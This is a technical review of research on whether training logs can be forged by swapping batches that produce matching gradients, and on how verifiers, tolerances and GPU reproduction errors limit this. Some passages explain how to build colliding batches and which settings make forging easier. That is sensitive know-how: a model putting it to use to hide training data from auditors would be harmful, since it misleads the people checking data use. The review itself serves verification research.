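A forged log passes if every step is within the verifier's tolerance. Researchers who think verifiers can catch substituted data suggest two methods. A verifier could allow no tolerance and prove that no other batch gives exactly the logged step, or it could allow some tolerance and check whether the logged data look unusual.

### Removing the tolerance

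*Unforgeability in Stochastic Gradient Descent* rules out exact forgeries. In a thesis that includes the same work, *Rigorous Security Analysis of Machine Learning Systems*, Baluta (2023) argues that training is deterministic for a fixed random seed. A verifier who recomputes an honest step should therefore reproduce the logged checkpoint bit for bit, and has no reason to accept a mismatch.

This fails for the floating-point numbers used in most training, where the order of addition changes the last digits. Fixed-point numbers have a set number of digits after the point, so adding them is exact, like adding whole cents. Baluta therefore defines exact forging only for fixed-point gradients.

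The definition is a game between a verifier and a forger. The verifier trains a model on a fixed dataset and gives the forger the dataset, every checkpoint and every batch. The forger wins if it finds, for a randomly chosen training step, a different batch of the same size from the same dataset that leads to exactly the same next checkpoint.

If such a batch exists, its gradients have the same sum as those of the original batch. Subtracting one sum from the other gives

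z₁g₁ + z₂g₂ + … + zₘgₘ = 0

where g₁ to gₘ are the gradients of the dataset's m examples at that checkpoint. Each z is 1 for an example that is only in the original batch, −1 for one that is only in the substitute, and 0 for all others. If the equation has no solution except all zeros, nobody can forge the step.

Searching directly for a solution would take far too long, so Baluta checks only whether the numbers are odd or even. Suppose a model has three parameters and the dataset has three examples, whose gradients, in units of the last digit, are (4, 8, 15), (−8, 5, 8) and (1, 8, 4). Only the first gradient has an odd third entry. If it appeared in the equation, with either sign, the third entry of the total would be odd and could not be zero, so z₁ must be 0. The second entry rules out the second gradient in the same way, and the first entry rules out the third, so no two different batches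 from this dataset can have the same gradient sum.

For a real network, the verifier builds a table with a row for each parameter and a column for each example, writing 1 where the gradient entry is odd and 0 where it is even. If no group of columns adds up to an even number in every row, the step is unforgeable. The verifier can check this without trying every group by computing the table's rank in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0. If some group does add up to an even number in every row, the test is inconclusive, because the gradients themselves may not cancel.

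### Tests on real checkpoints

Baluta ran the test on three image networks, at checkpoints from the first five passes through the data. The gradients had 26 binary digits after the point, a precision of about 10⁻⁸. The substitutes could come from 400 batches of 64 examples, 25,600 in total.

| Network and data | Parameters | Unforgeable checkpoints | Average time per checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
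| LeNet-5, handwritten digits (MNIST) | 61,706 | 25 of 25 | 23 seconds |
| ResNet-mini, small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 1,487,370 | 25 of 25 | 22 minutes |
| VGG-mini, small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 5,742,986 | 5 of 5 | 2 hours 40 minutes |

All 25 LeNet-5 checkpoints also passed with 51,200 examples, most of the MNIST training set.

We would expect these results if the last digits of gradients behave like coin flips. With 61,706 rows and 25,600 columns of coin flips, the chance of an inconclusive result is below 1 in 2³⁶¹⁰⁶. The test is inconclusive when the digits have more structure than coin flips would. For instance, two identical examples give identical columns, and an example that the model fits extremely well may have a gradient that rounds to zero everywhere. Checkpoints late in a long training run could therefore be harder to certify than the early ones in these experiments.

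The test's result also depends on numerical precision. On five LeNet-5 checkpoints, the test was always inconclusive with 13 or fewer binary digits and always conclusive with 21 or more. Baluta notes that forgeries accurate to about 10⁻⁴ therefore remain possible.

The proof doesn't quite apply to the training runs in the experiments. The software trained in floating point, and Baluta converted the gradients to fixed point afterwards. The equation also leaves out the learning rate and the batch size, which is valid only if scaling by them loses no digits. With a learning rate of 0.01 and batches of 64, the update is the sum of the gradients divided by 6,400. If the parameters have the same 26 binary digits as the gradients, two different sums can round to the same update. A verifier could avoid this problem by comparing the sums themselves or by storing the parameters with more digits.

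Baluta also argues that approximate forgeries can be detected later in training. When training continued from a forged checkpoint on the original batches, the parameters drifted away from those in the log. With VGG-mini, the gap shrank at first and took about 8,000 steps to exceed its starting size. But the usual check reloads the logged checkpoint before every step, so the verifier never sees this drift. A verifier who doesn't reload will also see honest runs drift, because rounding errors grow in the same way. If training is fully deterministic, the mismatch at the forged step is enough to reject the log.

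### Which data the forger may use

The test covers only the examples in the table, so it does not rule out forgeries that add edited photographs, newly collected data or synthetic images. Baluta accepts this limit and distinguishes a trainer who published the dataset before the dispute from one who can still choose it. A trainer who published only the final parameters could invent both the dataset and the log.

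Suppose a trainer has published a dataset and a photographer suspects that the training also used one of her pictures. The verifier can add the picture to the table and run the test. If the step is unforgeable, no batch drawn from the published data and the picture, other than the logged one, could have produced it. The test doesn't rule out batches that contained other unpublished data.

To show that the trainer never used the picture, the verifier has to repeat the test for every step. Five passes through CIFAR-10 in batches of 64 take about 3,900 steps. Testing them all for ResNet-mini would take about 58 days of computing at the speed in the table, although faster algorithms exist. Catching a trainer who did use the picture takes less work, because the forger has to replace it in every step where it appears. If any one of those steps can't be forged, an exact forgery of the log is impossible.

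The dataset must also have no more examples than the model has parameters. With more columns than rows, some group of columns always adds up to even numbers, so the test cannot be conclusive. Baluta gives the example of T5-base, a language model with about 220 million parameters, and C4, a web text collection with an estimated 365 million records.

*zkUnlearner* instead proposes limiting the forger's choice of batches by having a public source of randomness pick them. A forger who can choose any 64 of 60,000 examples has about 10²¹⁷ possible batches, but public randomness reduces this to the 938 batches in one pass through the data. The trainer would have to commit to the dataset and its order beforehand. Otherwise, they could keep reshuffling it until a convenient batch came up. The paper's theorem states that approximate forging becomes much less likely, but gives no figure.

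### How much of the input space matches a gradient

Dixit and colleagues allow the verifier some tolerance and ask how much of the space of possible data a forger could use. For an example x* and a model with parameters w, they define the ε-forging set as

all x for which ‖gradient at x − gradient at x*‖ ≤ ε

Here ε limits the mismatch between gradients, not between checkpoints. The substitute x can be any possible input, including one outside the dataset.

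The simplest case is linear regression, where the prediction is a weighted sum of the input numbers. The gradient is the error times the input, so a substitute example with exactly the same gradient must have an input on the same line through the origin as the original input, and a label that gives the right error. These substitutes form curves, which have no volume. If the model also has a bias, only the original example matches exactly.

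With a tolerance, the matching examples have some volume. If inputs have length at most R and labels lie between −R and R, the share of possible examples in the forging set satisfies

share ≤ d/(d − 1) × ε/R²

When ε is small compared with the length of the original gradient, a sharper bound shrinks in proportion to εᵈ. The substitute gradient then has to point in almost exactly the right direction, which becomes less likely with every added dimension.

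For example, with 10 inputs, R = 1, an original gradient of length 1 and ε = 0.01, the simple bound gives a share of at most 1.1%. The sharper bound gives about 0.36 × 0.01¹⁰, or 4 × 10⁻²¹, so someone drawing examples uniformly at random from the whole space would need at least 10²⁰ draws on average to find a match.

Dixit and colleagues prove similar bounds for networks with one layer of ReLU units, but with an extra factor for the number of ways the units can be active or inactive. With 784 inputs and 100 units, this factor is about 10³⁰, which makes the order-ε bound useless at any realistic tolerance. The sharper bound can still be useful despite such a factor, but only if ε is small enough compared with the gradients of the individual units.

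### The general bound and its weak directions

For smooth loss functions in general, Dixit and colleagues prove that

volume of the forging set ≤ C × ε^((d − r)/2)

where d is again the number of dimensions of the data and r limits the number of weak directions. A direction is weak if moving the input along it changes the gradient by less than γ times the distance moved, where γ is a fixed threshold. No point in the region may have more than r weak directions.

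The exponent comes from covering the region with small balls of radius proportional to √ε:

1. Inside such a ball, the gradient changes almost linearly with the input.
2. Matching inputs can therefore differ by only about ε in each strong direction, but by up to about √ε in each weak one.
3. The matching volume in one ball is thus at most proportional to ε^(d − r) × ε^(r/2).
4. Covering the whole region takes a number of balls proportional to ε^(−d/2), and multiplying gives ε^((d − r)/2).

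The proof requires a twice-differentiable loss and a limit, L, on how quickly the gradient's sensitivity to the input can change. Every point must also have at least one strong direction, since otherwise the gradient could be constant over a neighbourhood and forging would be trivial. Another theorem allows losses with kinks, such as those of leaky ReLU networks, if ε is small enough to keep the balls away from the kinks.

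The bound weakens as r approaches d, and the constant C weakens it further because C grows very quickly with d. The table applies the paper's formula to a 784-pixel image, with L and γ both set to 1 for illustration. The last column shows how small ε must be for the bound to exclude any part of the space.

| Weak directions (r) | Exponent of ε | ε must be below |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 392 | 7 × 10⁻⁵ |
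| 392 | 196 | 2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 700 | 42 | 3 × 10⁻³⁴ |
| 774 | 5 | 10⁻²⁷⁷ |

Dixit and colleagues acknowledge that r is hard to control in general, and calculate it only for linear regression, where it is 2. It can be much larger. If a model with one output and a squared-error loss predicts an example perfectly, a small change to the input affects the gradient only by changing the error. That leaves at most one strong direction, so r is at least d − 1 in any region that contains such an example. The bound is therefore weakest for well-fitted examples, which forgers have also found the easiest to replace.

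### Rare data and unusual data

A forger can construct a substitute example by solving equations instead of drawing examples at random. Suppose a linear regression model without a bias has weights (1, 1), and the forger wants to replace the input (1, 2), whose right answer is 1. The model predicts 3, so the error is 2 and the gradient is (2, 4). Doubling the input to (2, 4) raises the prediction to 6, and choosing 5 as the right answer makes the error 1, so the gradient is again (2, 4). Dixit and colleagues accept that a forger can do this, and their bounds limit only what random sampling is likely to find.

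A small share of an enormous space can also contain many substitutes. There are about 10¹⁸⁸⁸ possible greyscale images of 784 pixels, so if only a fraction of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ of them were substitutes, there would still be about 10¹⁷⁸⁸ substitutes.

Dixit and colleagues propose catching such a forger by running statistical tests on the logged batches. They expect these tests to reveal highly atypical examples, but they don't specify a test or try one. An auditor might compare the images' pixel statistics, or their distance from the nearest known photograph, with those of other data from the same source.

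But a set of images can be rare without the images looking unusual. Pictures of one particular kitchen, for example, are a tiny share of all photographs. The forging set might also contain ordinary-looking images, and a forger could search for them with an image generator, as some gradient inversion attacks do. A forger can also use only real examples from the dataset, as Thudi and colleagues did. An auditor then has to look for oddities in how the forger grouped the examples, and the forged batches of Kong and colleagues failed a standard test of random sampling. Typicality tests therefore don't rule out forging, but they reduce the number of substitutes a forger can use, especially when the tolerance is small.

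The probability bounds also assume that the data have a smooth density over the whole input space. Real photographs probably occupy a much thinner part of it, because most combinations of pixels look like noise. If so, volume in pixel space is a poor guide to how often real photographs match a gradient. Dixit and colleagues leave such data to future work.

### Why large batches make forging easier

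Matching data can be rare even if large random batches have nearly the same gradient, as Thudi and colleagues' theorem states, because averaging shrinks each example's contribution to the mismatch. When a forger replaces one example in a batch of B examples, a tolerance of ε for the whole batch allows a mismatch of B × ε for that example.

The linear regression example with 10 inputs, a gradient of length 1 and ε = 0.01 shows how quickly this matters.

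| Batch size | Mismatch allowed for the replaced example | Share of possible examples that match, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 4 × 10⁻²¹ |
| 10 | 0.1 | 4 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| 50 | 0.5 | 0.05% |
| 100 | 1 | No useful limit |

In a batch of 100, the original example contributes only 0.01 to the average. The forger can replace it with any example the model predicts perfectly, which has a gradient of zero. The general bound for a single replacement also grows in proportion to B^((d − r)/2).

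Replacing a whole batch at random requires a much larger batch. If the examples' gradients have a total variance of 1, the batch needs more than 20,000 examples to meet the same tolerance of 0.01.

Matching data is therefore rare when the tolerance is small for the batch size, but with a fixed tolerance it becomes common once the batch is large enough. If the verifier allows no tolerance, B × ε is zero for every batch size, so dilution doesn't help the forger.

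## When two batches have exactly the same gradient

A verifier who allows no tolerance will still accept a forged step if the substitute batch has exactly the same gradient as the original. Baluta's test can rule out such matches among the examples of a known dataset, but a forger could also edit images or make new ones. Whether batches with edited or new images can have the same gradient depends on the model, its current parameters and the batch size.

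### Collisions in a linear model

Take a linear model with two inputs, no bias and both weights at zero. It predicts 0 for everything, so under half the squared error, the gradient for one example is

−(right answer) × input

The input (1, 2) with right answer 2 has the gradient (−2, −4), and so does the input (2, 4) with right answer 1. Adding a bias makes their gradients differ, because the bias gradient is the error, which is −2 for the first example and −1 for the second. Dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient gives the input, so two different examples can't have the same gradient in this model unless their errors are zero.

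Two different batches can have the same average gradient even when the model has a bias. Suppose the model has one input and a bias, both parameters are zero, and every correct answer is 1. An example x then has the gradient (−x, −1). The batch x = 1 and x = 3 has the average gradient (−2, −1), and so does the batch x = 0 and x = 4. Restricting inputs to whole numbers would not rule out either batch.

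The same thing happens in an image classifier with no hidden layer and all weights at zero. It gives every class the same probability, so the gradient for several pictures of one class depends only on their pixel-by-pixel sum, by the gradient formula that Suliman and colleagues use. Swapping the left halves of two handwritten 7s changes both pictures but not their average gradient. Every pixel value is still a whole number from 0 to 255 and both labels are still 7, so this is an exact collision between valid batches.

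Two batches that have the same gradient at one step may have different gradients at the next. The one-input model starts with zero parameters and reaches w = 0.2 and b = 0.1 after one step with a learning rate of 0.1. At these new parameters, the gradient is (−0.8, −0.5) for the batch x = 1 and x = 3, but (−0.2, −0.5) for the batch x = 0 and x = 4. A forger would need a new substitute for each step in which the disputed example appears.

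### Twin data

Zhu and Blaschko (2020), in *R-GAP*, found that a single image can share its gradient with a dimmer or brighter copy of itself, which they call twin data. This happens in networks with ReLU units and no biases that distinguish two classes. Let m be the network's output, counted as positive when it favours the right class, and let the loss be log(1 + e⁻ᵐ). Multiplying each weight in a layer by its gradient and adding up the results gives

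−m ÷ (1 + eᵐ)

An attacker can calculate this number from the gradient and then try to work out m. Only one value of m fits if the network misclassifies the image, but two values usually fit if the network classifies it correctly. For example, m = 1.763 and m = 0.881 both give −0.258.

In a network without biases, halving the brightness of every pixel halves the output. An image with an output of 1.763 has the same gradient as its half-brightness copy. The copy produces activations half as large, but its prediction is also less confident, which makes the derivative of the loss with respect to the output exactly twice as large. The two effects cancel at every weight. An image with an output of 5 has the same gradient as an almost black copy with about 1.4% of its brightness.

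A gradient-matching search that Zhu and Blaschko started near the twin ended at the twin instead of the real image. They suggest that this partly explains why the 2019 attack by Zhu, Liu and Han depends so much on its random starting point. A bias in the first layer removes the ambiguity, because division then returns the original pixel values. A twin is also rarely a valid image, because pixel values must be whole numbers. A twin at half brightness, for example, has whole pixel values only if every original value is even.

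### A rank test for unique recovery

Zhu and Blaschko also proposed a way to estimate whether a network's gradient can determine a single image. Their attack works backwards from the output and solves linear equations for the input of each layer. Each of the layer's outputs, which the attack has already reconstructed, supplies one equation, and so does each weight's gradient. An earlier layer with more outputs than inputs adds further restrictions, which they call virtual constraints, because its outputs cannot all vary independently. For each layer, they calculate

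index = inputs − weights − outputs − virtual constraints

When the index is positive, there are too few equations to recover the layer's input completely. When it is negative, complete recovery is possible if enough of the equations are independent.

For example, suppose a network takes a small colour photograph with 3,072 pixel values, and its first layer applies four convolutional filters, each with 27 weights, at 256 positions. The layer has 108 weights and 1,024 outputs, so the index is 3,072 − 108 − 1,024 = 1,940, and many photographs fit the gradient. With twelve filters, the layer has 324 weights and 3,072 outputs, and the index falls to −324. The index understates the attacker's difficulty if the layer uses ordinary ReLU units, because an output of zero reveals only that the unit's input was not positive.

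Zhu and Blaschko compared the highest index of any layer with the error of reconstructed photographs in five networks.

| Highest index | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| −484 | 0.000000004 |
| −208 | 0.00027 |
| 316 | 0.013 |
| 405 | 0.056 |
| 405 | 0.063 |

Extra parameters in later layers did not make up for missing equations near the input. In a ResNet-18, removing one connection that substantially raised the index almost tripled the reconstruction error without reducing the network's accuracy.

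Chen and Campbell changed the measure to use the rank of the equations instead of their number, because some equations repeat others. They also average the shortfall over all layers, weighted according to each layer's position, and leave out the virtual constraints, which they consider redundant if an attacker solves all the layers together. Both measures apply to single images. A good score doesn't guarantee a unique answer, because the attack may still have to choose between two values of m.

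### Single examples in fully connected networks

Suliman and colleagues prove that in a fully connected network with biases, no two different examples with one-hot labels have the same gradient. A one-hot label is a list with a 1 for the right class and a 0 for every other class. The proof has two parts:

1. The first layer's bias gradients are the derivatives of the loss at its units. If two examples have the same derivatives and the same weight gradients, their inputs must be the same.
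2. Equal inputs produce equal predictions. The last layer's bias gradient is the predicted probabilities minus the label, so the labels must be the same too.

The first part relies on an unstated assumption that at least one derivative in the first layer is not zero. If an image activates none of the first layer's ReLU units, all the derivatives there are zero and the later layers receive nothing that depends on the image. All images that activate none of the units and have the same label therefore have exactly the same gradient. For instance, a single unit with weight 1 and bias −5 is inactive for both inputs 1 and 3, so they have the same gradient if they have the same label. Chen and Campbell state the nonzero condition explicitly in their own result about fully connected layers.

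These exceptions can be valid images, but they are likely only in narrow layers. If each unit were active for half of all images, independently of the others, about one image in 256 would activate none of 8 units. With 100 units, about one image in 10³⁰ would activate none. An entirely inactive ReLU layer later in the network has the same effect, because it stops the derivatives from reaching the layers before it.

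The condition on labels matters as well. Suppose the model predicts probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 for two classes. The one-hot label (1, 0) gives the last layer's biases a gradient of (−0.4, 0.4). The label (1.6, 0.4) gives the same gradient, because the cross-entropy gradient multiplies the prediction by the sum of the label's entries, here 2, before subtracting the label. A verifier should therefore check the labels in a log as well as the pixels.

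### Changes that cancel across a batch

When a batch has more than one example, a forger can make changes that cancel when the training program averages the gradients. For example, suppose a linear model has two inputs, both weights at 1 and a bias of 0. The batch contains (3, 4) with right answer 6 and (4, 2) with right answer 4. The model predicts 7 and 6, so the errors are 1 and 2.

Adding (1, −1) to an input doesn't affect its prediction, since one number rises as much as the other falls. The forger adds this change twice to the first input and subtracts it once from the second, which gives (5, 2) and (3, 3). The errors are still 1 and 2, and the changes to the gradient cancel:

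1 × (2, −2) + 2 × (−1, 1) = (0, 0)

Both batches have an average weight gradient of (5.5, 4) and a bias gradient of 1.5.

Suliman and colleagues extend this idea to fully connected networks. They write the changes as a table P, with a row for each pixel and a column for each picture, and require

W₁ᵀP = 0 and PD₁ = 0

Here W₁ contains the first layer's weights, and D₁ contains the derivative for each picture at each first-layer unit. The first equation keeps the input to every unit the same, so nothing changes in the later layers. The second makes the changes cancel in the first layer's weight gradient.

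A batch of b pictures with d pixels each has db unknowns. If the first layer has d₁ units, the two conditions contain d₁b and d₁d equations. There are infinitely many solutions whenever

db > d₁(d + b)

For a batch of 32 handwritten digits of 784 pixels each and a layer of 8 units, there are 25,088 unknowns and only 6,528 equations. With 100 units, the inequality holds only for batches of at least 115 digits, and with 784 units or more it never holds.

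The inequality is stricter than necessary because the two conditions overlap. Multiplying the first condition by D₁ and the second by W₁ᵀ gives the same d₁ × d₁ equations, so the count includes them twice. Counting them once shows that the construction works whenever the batch size and the number of pixels are both larger than the number of units.

| Units in the first layer | Smallest batch by the inequality | Smallest batch without duplicate equations |
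|---|---|---|
| 8 | 9 | 9 |
| 100 | 115 | 101 |
| 400 | 817 | 401 |
| 784 or more | None | None |

Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2020) had already proved in *Exploring the Security Boundary of Data Reconstruction via Neuron Exclusivity Analysis* that infinitely many batches have the same gradient when three conditions hold: the batch has more examples than the first layer has units, the layer has fewer units than the picture has pixels, and no example is the only one to activate a unit. If an example is the only one to activate some unit, it must be the same in every batch with that gradient, because division recovers it exactly. The other examples may still differ.

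Both groups built such batches. Suliman and colleagues altered 32 handwritten digits for a network with 8 hidden units and got a forging error of about 10⁻⁷. Pan and colleagues altered 8 medical images for a network with 7 units in its first layer and matched the gradient to about 10⁻⁸. They kept every pixel within the allowed brightness range, but the changes made almost every picture unrecognisable.

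Pan and colleagues proposed using such collisions to protect clients. Removing the ReLU function from the first layer makes every example contribute to every unit, so no example has a unit to itself. If a batch has more examples than the layer has units, infinitely many other batches could then produce the same gradient. In their experiments, removing ReLU from this layer had almost no effect on the networks' performance.

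This construction fails if the first layer has at least as many units as pixels and its weights have full rank, because any change to a picture then alters the input to some unit. The batch still might not be unique, since a substitute could change those inputs and produce the same average gradient, as twin data do in networks without biases.

### Counting equations and unknowns

A simpler count covers all possible substitutes. Wang, Lee and Lei (2023), in *Reconstructing Training Data from Model Gradient, Provably*, treat every input number and label in the batch as an unknown, and every entry of the gradient as an equation. For B examples with d inputs and one label number each, recovering the whole batch requires at least

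B × (d + 1) ≤ number of parameters

Their basic network has m hidden units and m × (d + 1) parameters, so the requirement becomes B ≤ m. Pan and colleagues found the same limit using a different method.

LeNet-5 has 61,706 parameters, so by this count its gradient can determine at most 78 handwritten digits. Thudi and colleagues forged LeNet-5 training steps with batches of 1,000 digits, which have almost 13 times as many unknowns as the gradient has entries. If pixels could take any value, some different batches of that size would have exactly the same gradient. Baluta's results for the same network don't contradict this, because they cover only batches made from digits already in the dataset. The gradient of the larger digit-recognition network used by McMahan and colleagues can determine at most 2,118 digits by the same count.

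Having enough equations doesn't guarantee a unique solution, since some may repeat others. Finding a solution can also be impractical. Wang and colleagues point out that the general problem is NP-complete even for a single example, so no known method solves every case efficiently.

A recovery attack may also fail on a batch with no known substitutes. If the first layer has 1,000 units, the construction with cancelling changes is certain to work only for batches of 1,001 or more photographs. If an attack fails on a smaller batch, the gradient may still determine the photographs.

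*SPEAR++* relies on a theorem that exactly one matrix Q separates the batch correctly if the batch is no larger than the layer's dimensions and the tables of inputs and derivatives have full rank. Other matrices fit the weight gradient equally well, so the attack needs the ReLU units' zeros to identify Q.

Wang and colleagues resolve this ambiguity with a three-dimensional table of numbers. Such a table normally splits into simple parts in only one way if the examples are independent, whereas a two-dimensional table can be the product of many different pairs of matrices. The server sends a network with random first-layer weights. The gradient of each unit's output weight then measures the batch from a random direction, and combining these measurements gives an estimate of the table.

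The estimate becomes more accurate as the network gets wider, and the method needs at least about as many units as inputs. Jeon and colleagues had argued that a gradient often contains too little information to recover the data without a prior. Wang and colleagues reply that for moderately wide networks, the earlier failures came from the search procedure. Their method recovers the examples approximately, at weights chosen for the purpose, so it doesn't rule out two batches having exactly the same gradient at the checkpoints of an ordinary training log.

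### Valid images with valid labels

A forger has to list pictures with whole pixel values from 0 to 255 and one-hot labels. The linear example above stayed within whole numbers because its errors were 1 and 2. With errors of 1 and √2, subtracting (1, −1) from the second input would have required adding √2 × (1, −1) to the first, whose values would no longer be whole. A classifier calculates its probabilities from exponentials, so its errors rarely have a simple ratio.

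If the altered pixels are rounded to the nearest whole value, the gradients no longer match exactly. For the batch of 32 digits and 8 units, if the derivatives at the units are typically 0.1 and the learning rate is 0.01, rounding moves the next checkpoint by roughly 2 × 10⁻⁵. This is over 100 times the error of 10⁻⁷ that Suliman and colleagues reached without rounding.

They also constructed substitutes with different labels, for classifiers without hidden layers:

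1. Choose an error for every picture and class, so that each picture's errors add up to zero and the errors vary enough to reproduce the gradient.
2. Solve linear equations for pictures that give the required gradient with those errors.
3. Run the new pictures through the model, and subtract the chosen errors from its predictions to get the labels.

This works if the batch size is larger than the gradient's rank, which is at most 9 for ten classes, so ten pictures are always enough. But each label is the model's prediction minus the chosen error, so it can contain any numbers. For example, if the model predicts (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and the forger chooses the errors (−0.1, 0.4, −0.3), the label is (0.8, −0.2, 0.4). To get one-hot labels, the forger would have to choose errors that fit the model's predictions for pictures that don't exist yet.

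Suliman and colleagues conjecture that finding a valid substitute may be computationally infeasible even for these simple classifiers. They searched exhaustively through tiny cases, with four-pixel images, three classes, and two to six brightness levels. In each of the 14 settings where the search was small enough to finish, they took one batch and found no other with the same gradient. The largest search covered about 7.6 million batches.

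That search is weak evidence about real pictures. Even the simpler of their two models has at least 12 gradient entries. At 32 bits per entry, there are up to 2³⁸⁴ possible gradients but only about 2²³ batches, so a match would have been a remarkable coincidence. The other model has ten hidden units for four pixels, which rules out cancelling changes for any batch size.

With larger pictures, there can be more possible batches than possible stored gradients. A picture of a digit with 784 pixels takes 6,272 bits to store, so a batch of 33 digits takes 206,976 bits. A network with 8 hidden units and ten outputs has 6,370 parameters, and its gradient takes 203,840 bits at 32 bits per entry. Even if the order of the digits is ignored, there are more than 2³⁰⁰⁰ times as many valid batches as possible stored gradients. Almost every valid batch must therefore share its stored gradient, bit for bit,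 with another valid batch. With 100 hidden units, a batch needs about 400 digits for the same argument to work.

This proves that valid collisions exist but doesn't show how to find them. The matching batch must differ in at least one picture, but that picture may not be the disputed one. Most combinations of pixels look like static, so most matching batches probably do too, and an auditor would notice them at once.

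Standard search methods are not precise enough to find an exact match. *Data Forging Is Harder Than You Think* (2024), an earlier workshop paper from the same research group, reports that simple gradient-based searches leave large errors. The volume bounds of Dixit and colleagues don't settle the conjecture either, because the valid images are a finite set of points, which has zero volume.

Lattice reduction, a family of algorithms that find small whole-number solutions to linear equations, might be a more promising approach for a forger. The forger could fix one pattern of pixel changes that no first-layer unit responds to, and look for 32 small whole numbers, one for each picture, that make the changes cancel at all 8 units. The altered pixels would also have to stay between 0 and 255, which is awkward for digits on a black background because black pixels are already at 0. Lattice reduction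 is often manageable with a few dozen unknowns but becomes very hard with several hundred, so the conjecture is more plausible for wide layers than for a layer of 8 units.

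## How much mismatch a verifier must accept

A forger who can't match a gradient exactly has to rely on the verifier's tolerance, which exists to let honest steps pass despite reproduction errors. Approximate forging is therefore a practical threat only if its errors are about as small as reproduction errors.

### Why honest steps don't repeat exactly

*Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the order of addition changes the result. The numbers are 65,504, −65,504 and 1, stored in float16, a 16-bit format whose values are 32 apart near 65,504. Adding the first two gives 0, and then adding 1 gives 1. Adding the last two first gives exactly −65,503, which float16 can't represent, so the result is rounded to −65,504. Adding 65,504 then gives 0.

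A graphics processor (GPU) splits a long sum into parts, adds them in parallel and combines the results. The order of addition depends on the routine the software uses. Many programs choose routines by auto-tuning, which means timing several and keeping the fastest. Suliman and colleagues point out that which routine is fastest can depend on what else the machine is running, so the same step may use different routines at different times. Some routines also add each partial result to the total as soon as it is ready, so small delays can change the order.

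Different GPUs divide the work differently, and they may also round differently. Badash and colleagues multiplied two short lists of numbers whose correct result was 0.002. NVIDIA's A100 GPU returned 0.002, but its L40S returned 0. *OPEN-1B* describes further differences. When multiplying two numbers and adding a third, some hardware rounds once and some rounds twice. Apple's GPUs replace extremely small numbers with zero, but NVIDIA's don't by default. The random numbers used in training can also differ between platforms, even with the same seed.

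### Measured reproduction errors

Suliman and colleagues measured these errors on four small models, all trained with a learning rate of 0.01. They ran the verifier's check on honest logs ten times and recorded the largest distance.

With ordinary 32-bit numbers, no error was larger than about 10⁻⁶. For LeNet-5 with batches of 100, the error was about 10⁻⁸, roughly the error that would result if six or seven of the network's 61,706 parameters were off by one unit in the last digit.

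Changing the batch size from 50 to 2,000 changed the error by at most a factor of ten. Larger models didn't consistently have larger errors. The transformer, a small language model, had larger errors than an image network with almost nine times as many parameters.

Errors were much larger with mixed precision, which speeds up training by doing many calculations in 16 bits. The table gives the largest errors for two 16-bit formats, float16 and bfloat16. Bfloat16 covers a wider range of values but keeps fewer digits.

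| Model and data | Parameters | Float16 | Bfloat16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected network, census records | 1,601 | 4.2 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ |
| LeNet-5, handwritten digits | 61,706 | 9.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 6.6 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Transformer, film reviews | 657,758 | 4.7 × 10⁻⁵ | Not given |
| VGG-mini, small photographs | 5,742,986 | 7.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 6.0 × 10⁻⁴ |

Suliman and colleagues also tested recomputation on a different GPU, using an RTX 4090 and an older Tesla V100. They ran LeNet-5 with and without the software's deterministic mode, which turns off auto-tuning and fixes the order of operations on a given machine.

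| Recomputation of LeNet-5 steps, 32-bit | Auto-tuning on | Deterministic mode |
|---|---|---|
| On the same type of GPU | 10⁻⁸ | 0 |
| On the other type of GPU | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁶ |

Deterministic mode removed the error when the hardware and software matched, but made it ten times larger between the two GPUs. The mode fixes the order of operations on each GPU, but that order differs between the two. Suliman and colleagues don't try to explain the size of individual errors, partly because NVIDIA doesn't publish its GPU software's source code.

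### Measured forging errors

They then forged steps from the same models using Thudi and colleagues' candidate search. When the search replaced the whole batch, the forging error was at least 10,000 times the largest reproduction error for every model, in both 32-bit and float16 training. In bfloat16 it was still about 100 times larger. A verifier who knew the normal reproduction error would easily notice these forgeries.

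For LeNet-5 in 32-bit arithmetic, this means a forging error of roughly 10⁻⁴ or more, compared with the 10⁻⁶ that Thudi and colleagues reported for the same network. Differences in batch size and in how well the model fitted the data might explain the gap. Even an error of 10⁻⁶ is about 100 times the noise on matching hardware, but it is no larger than the difference between the two GPUs in deterministic mode.

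Replacing one example worked much better. In 32-bit training with batches of 2,000, the forging error ranged from about ten to nearly 100,000 times the noise. In bfloat16 with batches of 100, the error was at most about ten times the noise and sometimes no larger than the noise.

These errors were smaller when the model's loss on the disputed example was smaller, because a small loss usually means a short gradient. Two short gradients are close together whichever way they point, but a long gradient is close only to gradients of similar length and direction. Suliman and colleagues found no correlation between the forging error and the pixel distance between two digits.

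### How the tolerance limits the forger

For plain SGD, the forging error from replacing one example is

learning rate × distance between the two examples' gradients ÷ batch size

This formula shows how much two examples can differ before a verifier with a given tolerance detects the swap. The table applies it to LeNet-5, with a learning rate of 0.01 and batches of 100. Each tolerance is the reproduction error that Suliman and colleagues measured under those conditions.

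| Conditions the tolerance has to allow for | Tolerance | Largest gradient distance that passes |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit, same type of GPU | 10⁻⁸ | 0.0001 |
| 32-bit, other type of GPU | 10⁻⁷ | 0.001 |
| 32-bit, other type of GPU, deterministic mode | 10⁻⁶ | 0.01 |
| Float16 | 9.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.09 |
| Bfloat16 | 6.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.66 |

With the bfloat16 tolerance, a forger could replace an example whose gradient has length 0.6 with any example that the model predicts almost perfectly. With batches of 1,000, every distance in the last column would be ten times larger.

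The trainer usually chooses the precision, batch size and learning rate, so a trainer who plans to forge can choose settings that make forging easier. Suliman and colleagues mention an extreme case, in which the learning rate is so small that any batch falls within the tolerance. They note that a verifier might find such a learning rate suspicious.

### The dispute over zero tolerance

Baluta argues that a verifier should accept no error. The table of GPUs supports this for matching hardware and software, where the error was zero. Suliman and colleagues agree that zero tolerance is possible under those conditions, and that high-stakes uses such as medical models may require it. But they consider it unrealistic as a general rule, because a verifier often won't have the original equipment.

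In one scenario, a verifier measures errors of 10⁻⁸ on an RTX 4090 and adopts that as the tolerance. An honest trainer who used a V100 could submit a true log with errors of up to 10⁻⁶. The verifier would reject it and might accuse the trainer of fraud. Raising the tolerance to 10⁻⁶ would prevent this but also let a forger replace a training example with one whose gradient is 100 times further away.

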